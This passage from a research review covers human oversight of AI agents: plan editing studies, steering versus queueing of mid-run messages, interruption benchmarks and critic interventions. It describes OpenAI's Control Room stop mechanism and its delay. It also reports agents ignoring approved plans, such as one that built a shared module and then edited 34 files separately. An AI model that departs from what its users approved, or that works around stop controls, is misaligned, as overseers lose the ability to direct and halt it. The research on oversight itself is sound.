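*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The experimenters chose six everyday tasks for the agent to do in a simulated environment, three for which its original plan was flawed and three for which it was sound.

They divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the agent during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. During execution, participants could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene during execution did so at least once.

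The experimenters rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plans | Success: neither | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
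| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the original plan put both in one step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it left one transaction out. Splitting the step fixed this, but most participants did not split it, even though the tutorial had explained the rule. To see the fault, they had to know how the agent would execute the plan as well as what the plan contained.

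Editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and of the flawed plan for the TV repair. A plan rated 5 can only stay the same or get worse, so some decline was likely. Participants may also have removed details that the agent needed. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. On the alarm task, the poorer plans led to significantly fewer correct results.

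In the groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome, and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one. Participants who could edit judged the plans no better. In all four groups, about half of the judgments were right, roughly what a person would score by trusting every original plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the clear, logical layout made the plans look reliable. People who edited plans reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans.

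The trip had the opposite problem. Its plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Only people who could step in during execution had a chance to correct this, and their success rate was still below one in four. Across the experiment, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent could not produce a valid action at some step, a problem that should be less common with current models.

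### Editable plan graphs

If plans are hard to correct as text, a diagram might make the work easier. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built AMBIPOM, which shows a plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for a specialized agent, and each arrow shows which result the next subtask needs. Users can change a plan in four ways:

- comment on the whole plan, which a model then rewrites
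- select some of the boxes and have the model rewrite only those
- edit boxes and arrows by hand
- have the model split a box or merge several into one

Thirteen people from an industrial research lab corrected faulty plans for questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They worked on four questions with AMBIPOM and four with a basic version that offered only comments on the whole plan and simple manual edits.

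Overall, five participants preferred model-assisted splitting and merging, four preferred comments on selected boxes, and four preferred comments on the whole plan. Nobody preferred manual editing, although participants often used it for small repairs after the model had made a larger change. For changes to the plan's structure, seven preferred model-assisted splitting and merging. Preferences were almost evenly divided for changes of meaning.

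Participants answered 63% of the questions correctly with AMBIPOM's extra tools and 71% with the basic version, a difference of four answers out of 52. Ten of the 13 participants preferred to review the plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. As they tired, participants checked intermediate results less and accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

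A separate test with deliberately damaged plans suggests why local comments can fail. When the model revised only the selected part, it left the rest of the plan intact, and the new part nearly always connected to it. But the resulting plan's structure was usually further from the correct one than when the model rewrote the whole plan. On mathematics problems, 84% of fully rewritten plans led to the correct answer, compared with 55% of locally revised plans. Showing the model the full plan during local revision raised the lower figure to 66%. A reviewer who comments on one step should therefore also check the steps that depend on it.

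### Whether the agent keeps to the plan

Approval only helps if the agent then does what the user approved. Felder and colleagues tested this with Waypoint, a tool that lets developers comment on specific passages of a plan, reject assumptions and add tests that the finished work must pass. The plan labels each assumption by what supports it: evidence in the project's files, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

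With Waypoint, developers made more requests about tests (20, compared with 6 in ordinary plan mode) and about what the software should do (15, compared with 7). The agents followed 31 of the 33 requests that Felder and colleagues could trace from the Waypoint plans into the finished work, and 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans. In one ordinary plan, a developer asked the agent to route database access through a shared module so that it would not have to change 83 places separately. The agent created the module, used it once, and then edited the other places individually across 34 files.

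Better review may not be the main reason for this difference. Waypoint also instructs the agent to run the agreed checks and record the evidence while it works. Six of the seven neglected requests in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments. Review and revision also took longer with Waypoint, an average of 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2.

The experiment found no evidence that plan review made the software work better. Every implementation passed all the tests of the required features, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. But the tests missed some faults. One agent's implementation passed even though it left out the web and mobile changes in the agent's plan.

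*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs under different instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Agents solved more tasks with this plan than without one, even though they often skipped or reordered its steps, but a poor plan was worse than none. Even sensible steps added near the start could lower success when they did not match the model's usual way of working, so a reviewer's reasonable suggestion can still do harm. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success.

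### Planning in stages

A more basic problem with relying on plan review is that some facts appear only during execution. An agent that reads the ledger in plan mode might learn that the company uses two calendars, but not that a calculation will fail or that the board will find the finished chart confusing. Users also change their minds when they see results. Even with questions and a plan beforehand, participants in the spreadsheet study gave some of their requirements only after the agent had started work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people could not revise the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who then discovered a missing step could not add it.

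One option is for an agent to plan only as far as the known facts allow. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two strategies for agents that cannot see their whole environment. A conservative agent plans to an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there. An aggressive agent fills every gap with an assumption, plans all the way to the final goal, and revises the plan only when the environment rejects an action.

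The aggressive strategy is risky in office work, where the software may not flag a wrong action. For example, a spreadsheet gives no error when a table shows calendar quarters instead of fiscal ones. For the quarterly report, a first stage could therefore end once the agent has read the ledger and found which calendars the company uses. The user would confirm the right calendar before the agent planned the table, and would see the table before the agent planned the charts and the email to the board.

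The Excel prototype supports this way of working with a button that executes only the first few steps, and 6 of the 24 participants used it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a more selective approach. When an agent is about to execute a plan, it looks for unresolved choices that matter to the result and asks the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. It can do the rest of the work in the meantime.

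Staged planning takes more of the user's attention, and people tire of checking, so it matters where the later checks are placed. A user who approves ten short plans by pressing Enter has less control than one who reads a single plan carefully. Stages are most useful when the agent is about to learn something that could change the plan, or to do something it cannot undo.

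## New instructions in the middle of a run

A user who spots a mistake while the agent is working can send a correction immediately, but the agent may not read it until much later, because the harness controls when the message is added to the context. In experiments with web agents, new instructions usually helped even late in a run, although some agents kept using results that were now out of date. Models that received a correction in the middle of their reasoning sometimes doubted that it was genuine.

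### How a message reaches a working agent

A harness can deliver a message in three ways.

| Delivery | When the agent reads the message | What happens to the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | After the turn ends | It finishes, and so does the rest of the turn |
| Steering | Before the model's next decision in the same turn | It finishes |
| Aborting | As soon as the action has stopped | It stops |

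Suppose an agent is running a long calculation for the quarterly report when the user remembers that the report should use fiscal quarters and sends a correction. If the harness queues the message, the agent completes the report with calendar quarters, and may email it to the board, before it reads the correction. With steering, the agent reads the correction when the calculation ends. If the user aborts, the agent reads it without completing the calculation.

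GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains how steering works in a toolkit for building agents on Copilot. The harness holds a steering message until just before it next calls the model, then adds it to the conversation as a new user message. If the agent has already chosen a tool call, that call still runs. If the turn ends before the harness can deliver the message, the message goes to the front of the queue for the next turn.

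Models can also request several tool calls at once. The harness of the agent OpenClaw runs the whole batch before it checks for new messages, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If one batch saves the quarterly report and then emails it, a steering message that arrives during the save comes too late to prevent the email, so the user would have to abort to stop it.

Products differ in how they handle messages sent mid-run by default. In the command-line version of Codex, pressing Enter sends a message into the current turn (steering) and pressing Tab saves it for the next one (queuing), as Vaughan (2026) explains in *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI*. Replit also offers both options and steers by default, according to its page *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. GitHub's toolkit queues messages unless the developer chooses otherwise, but GitHub's own command-line agent has no separate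 queue, and every message steers.

The names "queue" and "steer" can mislead. Claude Code "queues" a message when the user presses Enter, but delivers it as soon as the current tool calls finish, which other companies call steering. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* says that only commands wait until the turn ends. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, one user reported that "Steer" in the Codex app waited until the turn ended.

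Sending a message immediately does not always stop the work. In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter moves a running shell command to the background, where it continues while the agent reads the message. A command that is filling a table with the wrong figures will keep filling it. If the current work cannot move to the background, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn instead. Esc always interrupts the turn. Kiro, another coding agent, lets the user cancel the current work and redirect the agent while a steering message is waiting, according to Kiro's *Queue steering*.

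GitHub advises developers to queue most messages and steer only when the agent is doing the wrong thing. It warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests aborting and starting over if the direction changes a lot. The coding agent Amp switched its default from queueing to steering. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* explains that with steering, the agent acts on feedback sooner and wastes less time on unnecessary checks. It suggests starting a message that should wait with "When done, then".

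Neither company gives measurements to support its default, and the better choice probably depends on the message. A correction should arrive before the agent does more work that depends on the mistake. A request for an extra chart can wait, and may distract the agent if it arrives early.

### How long a stop can take

A written stop order works only if the agent reads and obeys it. Software outside the agent can instead stop the model from running any further, which works however the model would have responded to the order. OpenAI has built a system of this kind for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

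凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

A cache in the permission check causes the delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is working again.

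An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, and a single action can send an email. Refusing further output also does not end a command the agent has already started, so a stop needs other protection. For models in research, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names containment in sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach.

### Web agents that receive new instructions

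Delivery only determines when the agent can read a message. To test what agents do next, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a platform for software projects, an online shop, a system for managing a shop, and a map. They wrote three versions of each task:

- **Addition:** the first request lacks a detail, and the user supplies it later.
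- **Revision:** the first request contains a wrong detail, and the user corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra condition, and the user withdraws it.

Claude Opus 4.5 drafted the requests and messages, and the researchers reviewed them. In every version, the first request and the later message together mean the same as the original task, so the correct result does not change.

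The agent first attempts the task with only the initial request. The experimenters then replay that run up to a chosen point, normally 60% of the way through, insert the message and let the agent continue. They do not reset the website. They judge both the original and interrupted runs against the user's final intention.

To see how quickly agents adapt, they calculate the share of runs that succeed within $k$ actions of the message:

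$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions run $i$ takes to succeed after the message. The term in brackets is 1 if the run succeeds within $k$ actions and 0 otherwise.

Most of the successes come within about ten actions. When the message adds a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds in roughly 50% of runs within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches 40% and 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches 33% and 38%. The tasks are short, however. With the incomplete request and no message, the average run lasts only 11 to 15 actions, so ten actions may be enough to redo most of the task.

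The following success rates compare runs without and with the message, which arrives 60% of the way through. They are calculated from the counts that Zou and colleagues report.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
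| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Each model's success rate with the message is similar for all three kinds of change. The gains differ mainly because the success rates without a message differ. An agent given a wrong detail almost always fails without a correction, but an agent given an unnecessary condition sometimes gets the right answer anyway, even though Zou and colleagues intended every message to be essential.

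Agents sometimes failed a task after receiving a message mid-run, even though they had solved the same task without one. Across the six models, agents solved 203 retraction tasks while still following the extra condition, but failed 45 of them after a message withdrew it. Some of these failures may be due to chance. But a user who withdraws a harmless condition gains little even if the agent succeeds, and risks confusing it.

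A message that adds a detail mid-run barely changes the average number of actions, but most models write more text. Opus averages 138 extra tokens (word fragments) per run and Haiku averages 1,699. Haiku's extra text is concentrated in tasks it fails with or without the message, so a lot of new reasoning after an interruption is not a sign that the agent has adapted.

Zou and colleagues also split the changes to a task into three messages of mixed kinds. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after all three. After the third message, Opus had all the information it needed, but it still did worse than when a task changed through a single addition, revision or retraction. Several small corrections may be harder to combine than one, although these tasks also began with more faults. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not improve after the third message.

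### Early and late interruptions

In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues sent the message at four different points. These are the success rates for four of the six models:

| Model | No message | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 44% | 30% | 28% | 24% |
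| Qwen3 | 7% | 32% | 33% | 27% | 28% |

The kind of change is almost certainly addition, though Zou and colleagues do not name it. The success rates without a message are close to those for additions in the main experiment and far from those for revisions and retractions.

The paper concludes that large models do better when new instructions arrive later in a run, because they can reuse their earlier progress, while smaller models do worse. The evidence is thin. Opus solved 16 more tasks when the message came 80% of the way through the run than when it came at 20%, but Sonnet solved eight fewer and Qwen3 solved six fewer. With 165 tasks, differences of six or eight could easily be due to chance.

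Haiku's large fall is also doubtful because its results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, to the last decimal place. Someone probably copied them from one model to the other. They look like DeepSeek's, because the duplicated figure at 60% is 28%, and in the main experiment DeepSeek solved 30% of the addition tasks with a message at that point, while Haiku solved 38%. Mistral's result at 80% is also identical to Qwen3's. Without the duplicates, there is no clear evidence that any of the six models gets much worse at using an added detail as the run goes on.

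It is also unclear whether agents had fewer actions left after a late message. The underlying tasks normally allow up to 30 model calls, and Zou and colleagues do not specify whether the count restarts at the interruption. Even if it doesn't, this should matter little for an average run. An agent interrupted at 80% of a 15-action run has used 12 actions and would still have 18. In a run that was already heading for the limit, it would have only six.

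Late messages seem to help much more in these results than in the short tool-use tasks of Gulati and colleagues, where learning the goal 70% of the way through no longer helped. This may be partly because Gulati and colleagues time their messages by the length of the average oracle run, so an agent may already have finished when the message comes. Zou and colleagues use the length of the agent's own run, so the agent always has some work left. Another reason may be that a web agent can usually return to a search form and change one field.

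InterruptBench has no oracle runs, so its results show that a late message is much better than none, but not how much the user loses by sending it late.

### When the agent keeps an old result

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page of a map site, enters the city centre as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start at Randyland, a Pittsburgh art museum.

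In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the "From" field. The site still shows the times for the old route, and the agent reports the difference between those times. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point, has the site recalculate the routes, and reads the new times before it answers.

The times in the failed run are an example of stale state, which are results in the environment that were correct under the old instructions and remain after the instructions change. Nothing on the page marks them as wrong. The agent's context contains the user's message, but also a page with exactly the kind of answer the agent is looking for.

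Fixing this mistake takes only a few actions, so the amount of work to redo cannot explain the failure. The agent has to notice that the times depend on a field it filled in earlier. Longer tasks have more of these dependencies. For example, if the agent regroups the table in the quarterly report by fiscal quarter, a chart it has already exported as an image will still show calendar quarters.

Zou and colleagues do not count how many failures had this cause. If it is common, users could help by stating both the new fact and the results that need to change, for example, "Start from Randyland, and calculate both routes again." They could also check whether the settings on the final page match the answer. InterruptBench does not test either precaution.

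### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A reasoning model can write a long chain of intermediate thoughts before each action. A message that arrives during this time usually has to wait, because harnesses deliver steering messages between steps. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of delivering messages during the reasoning instead.

They used school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), questions from a demanding mathematics competition (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The models worked without tools. Wu and colleagues first recorded a model's complete reasoning on each problem, then cut it off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue. For each cut-off point $X$ and message $i$, they measured the probability that the new answer $a'$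 matches the correct answer $a^*$:

$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$$

The message was an order to stop and answer, a request to hurry, or a change to the problem. These interruptions caused different failures, and timing affected them differently.

#### Orders to stop

Models generally answered more accurately when they had more time to reason, so an early stop did the most harm. Stopping them early also did not always save time, because on the harder problems they often continued their reasoning in the answer, which could be up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, models continued their reasoning in code comments.

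In one example, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to answer before working this out and gave Caroline's age as 12. It then explained the problem step by step and got 24. A harness that took the first answer would have used the wrong age.

#### Requests to hurry

When asked to hurry, models mostly wrote less and remained about as accurate on easy problems. On harder ones, they sometimes broke off their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic and count it whenever a model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context space. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

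For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the panic rate on the competition problems depended strongly on timing.

| Point of the request | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one of these problems, the model had to calculate the chance that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won a prize. The model had already found that 115 draws win a prize, and only one of them wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it simplified the fraction wrongly and wrote 1/105.

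A request to hurry near the end is safer than an earlier one, but often pointless. When interrupted 90% of the way through a task, some models wrote more than they would have uninterrupted, because they stopped to consider the request. Someone waiting for an agent that has almost finished should probably let it finish.

#### Changes to the problem

Wu and colleagues altered the problems for this test and then sent a message that restored the original version. For example, a programming problem might give the range of a jury's scores as 0 to $y$, and the message would correct this to 1 to $y$.

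Accuracy fell by up to 60%, especially when the correction came late. A late correction invalidates more of the AI's earlier reasoning, whereas a late order to stop does less harm because little work remains. The commitment model predicts this pattern, seen here in a setting where the AI has no files or web pages to repair.

Wasted reasoning caused some of the errors, but the models also often doubted the correction, compared it repeatedly with the original wording and went back to their first approach. At the 30% point, this "self-doubt" accounted for about 80% of the errors after corrections, even though the general instructions had told the models to expect updates from the user. GPT-OSS-20B rarely showed self-doubt.

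To reduce the problem, the experimenters followed the correction with a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on the harder tasks, though Qwen3 remained fragile in programming. Continuing from the correction also usually produced less text than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy hardly changed with the timing of the correction, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original length.

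The result probably overstates the problem for users of current coding agents. In the main experiment, the correction appeared inside the model's reasoning, where an unexplained message might well look suspicious. Steering usually adds a correction as a separate user message. When Wu and colleagues tested this, the models did better than with the unexplained insertion and only slightly worse than with the added sentences. An agent also has good reason not to trust text just because it is labeled as verified, since a web page or file could contain the same label.

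#### Which models the results cover

The six models in InterruptBench all date from 2025, so newer agents may well adapt better. It is also not clear which Qwen3 model Zou and colleagues tested, because they name a 480-billion-parameter version when describing the experiment and a 235-billion-parameter version when reporting the results.

Wu and colleagues mainly tested three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, but they found the same failures in larger and newer ones, including GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Nano. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases when asked to hurry, compared with 30.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, although its reasoning leaked into the answer less. When given corrections, the smallest Qwen3 model did much worse than the larger ones, losing up to 75% of its accuracy on the easier problems.

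Companies do not let outside researchers interrupt the hidden reasoning of their commercial models, so Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts in its answer instead. All three failures also appeared in this mode, but the model performs far worse in it than with its normal reasoning.

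## Warnings and advice in the middle of a run

A critic's message can rescue a failing run or derail one that would have succeeded. In experiments, warnings without advice have helped little and sometimes done a lot of harm, even when the critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones. Advice about what to do next has worked better, and one small critic trained on the effects of its own advice more than doubled an agent's success rate.

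### When an intervention pays off

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out a simple rule. Suppose an agent fails a share $p$ of its tasks when it works alone. An intervention rescues a share $r$ of those failures (the recovery rate) and spoils a share $d$ of the successes (the disruption rate). The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The intervention helps if $p\,r$ is larger than $(1-p)\,d$. Collecting the terms with $p$ on one side gives

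$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

A pilot tested this on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores in a simulated home described in text. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the time. The intervention had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. In 100 runs, the intervention would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6.2 of the 11 successes, a net gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points.

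The pilot's measured gain of 4.7 points is not evidence for the rule, because the formula follows from the definitions of the three rates and must reproduce the result of the runs that supplied them, apart from rounding. Testing the rule requires checking whether a pilot predicts the results of new runs. In the full evaluation with 202 tasks, Qwen-3-8B gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the type of intervention, so the pilot's estimate was in the right direction but too large.

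The rates are also uncertain because the pilot was so small. The published figures are consistent with three runs of each task, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, which would put the threshold between about 73% and 86%.

The rule explains why an intervention that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one. With the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed only half of its tasks would lose 22 points from the intervention.

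### An accurate critic and its warnings

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failing run a higher failure score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. The harness intervened when the score rose above 60%, up to three times per run, and each run had at most 15 actions.

They compared two interventions. With rollback, the harness undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. With an appended warning, the action stood, but the agent received a message that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and that the agent should reconsider. They tested each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, making four versions.

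The tasks came from ALFWorld, HotPotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) and GAIA (assistant tasks that need web searches and other tools). The table gives each agent's success rate alone and in the best and worst of the four versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
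| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version did better than the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The other losses on GAIA are less certain, because with 30 tasks the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with appended warnings. Neither intervention was consistently better, since rollback did less harm to Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA but appended warnings did slightly better on ALFWorld.

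#### Perfect prediction and a second attempt

To see how much a better critic could achieve, Vasudev and colleagues calculated an oracle ceiling, the success rate if the harness had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. The ceiling minus the agent's own success rate gives the recoveries, and the ceiling minus the actual success rate with interventions gives the disruptions. We can use these differences to calculate the rule's rates for HotPotQA, here for rollback with corrected scores.

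| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate alone | 43% | 30% | 36% |
| Recovery rate | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| Disruption rate | 18% | 9% | 46% |
| Threshold | 49% | 36% | 81% |
| Actual change (points) | −2.3 | −1.6 | −25.5 |
| Gain with perfect prediction | +7.7 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Gain from best of two runs | +11.0 | +6.7 | +11.0 |

All three agents fail less often than their threshold requires. The paper's appendix lists other totals, but they can't come from the same comparison. For GLM-4.7, they show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions in 323 runs, a gain of 14 points, although the agent gained nothing on HotPotQA or GAIA.

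In the last row, the agent instead attempts the task twice without interference, and a perfect judge picks the better result. The gain is 6.7 to 11.0 points in the table but 11 to 17 in the paper's text. Even the lower figures beat perfect prediction for every agent, meaning that starting again rescued more failed tasks than interrupting the failing run did.

A second attempt also shows how much of the measured disruption could be due to chance. Qwen-3-8B's gain of 11 points means that a second attempt solved 26% of the tasks the first had failed. The two attempts succeed equally often on average, so the second must also have failed 19% of the tasks the first had solved. Rollback disrupted 18%, which is no more than chance would explain. It seems to have hurt the agent mainly by rescuing fewer failures than a fresh start would. The pattern for GLM-4.7 is similar. For MiniMax-M2.1, however,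 chance would explain a disruption rate of about 17%, and the actual rate was 46%. These estimates assume that runs with rollback differed from the originals as much as a second attempt would. If they shared random seeds, chance explains less of the disruption.

In practice, no judge is perfect. When one of two runs succeeded and the other failed, choosing by the critic's scores picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and in 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. A second attempt also roughly doubles the cost, and it is only safe if each run has its own copy of the environment and takes no action outside it. For example, an agent can safely prepare a quarterly report twice if neither run emails the board.

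### Why warnings at the first steps did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trace nearly all the harm to interventions at steps 0 and 1. They define these as cases where the agent would have succeeded on its own within its first two steps. On HotPotQA, agents can often answer immediately from memory, so the first step may also be the last, and the warning comes when the answer is already finished.

For example, one question asks which star of the television series *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without answering. For another question, the correct answer was "yes", but after a single intervention the agent answered with a line of code that would have calculated it.

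Much of MiniMax-M2.1's sharp drop in performance came from running out of steps. On HotPotQA, it gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without interventions and 46.1% of runs with them. The experiment limited each run to 15 actions, and a higher limit might have saved some of these runs.

The critic also intervened far more often than one might expect from its AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B received at least three interventions on 78. It had solved 58 of the 100 alone, including at least 36 of those 78. AUROC measures how well a critic ranks runs, and a critic can rank them well while scoring most of the successful ones above 60%. Intervening equally often at random steps gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic and 57% for the agent alone.

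This need not conflict with Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about the goal helps most after the first action, because the messages in the two experiments tell the agent different things. Goal information such as "Use CSV" changes the output format and leaves the rest of a sound plan alone. A bare warning does not identify anything to change, so an agent that already has the right answer can only ignore the warning or move away from the answer. The first action also comes at a different stage of the work in the two experiments. Gulati and colleagues' short tasks take at least six actions, so an agent that learns the format after the first one still has nearly all of its work ahead.

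Early warnings did bring small gains on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B nearly always fails, but these disappeared when the harness waited until after step 5. The success rate was then 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with appended warnings, compared with 5.8% for the agent alone. On HotPotQA, the same delay did slightly better than intervening at any step (53% compared with 51%). All of these differences are close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, but they fit the rule. Early warnings can disrupt many runs that would have succeeded if the agent often succeeds within two steps, but few if it almost always fails.

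Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the standard warning with a message about the particular run. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, this raised the success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without warnings. For MiniMax-M2.1, it lowered the success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote these messages, so they could not contain facts that the agent lacked. The published template consists of an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for a different approach, which is closer to a stronger warning than to a diagnosis.

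### Training a critic on the agent's final result

A critic that predicts failure learns nothing about whether its messages help. Polezhaev and colleagues train a critic called Caddie on exactly that:

1. An agent works on a task up to a randomly chosen step, between 1 and 10 for question answering. The agent's model stays unchanged throughout.
2. The critic reads the run so far and writes 16 different critiques. Each contains an analysis and advice for the next steps.
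3. The harness appends each critique to a separate copy of the run, and the agent continues to the end.
4. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. Training makes critiques that did better than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the critique's advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

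where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 critiques lead to success, those four have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, training discards the group because it contains nothing to compare. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong.

In the main tests, the agent decides when to consult the critic, up to three times per run. Both use Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table compares Caddie with two untrained critics on ALFWorld and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four linked facts.

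| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
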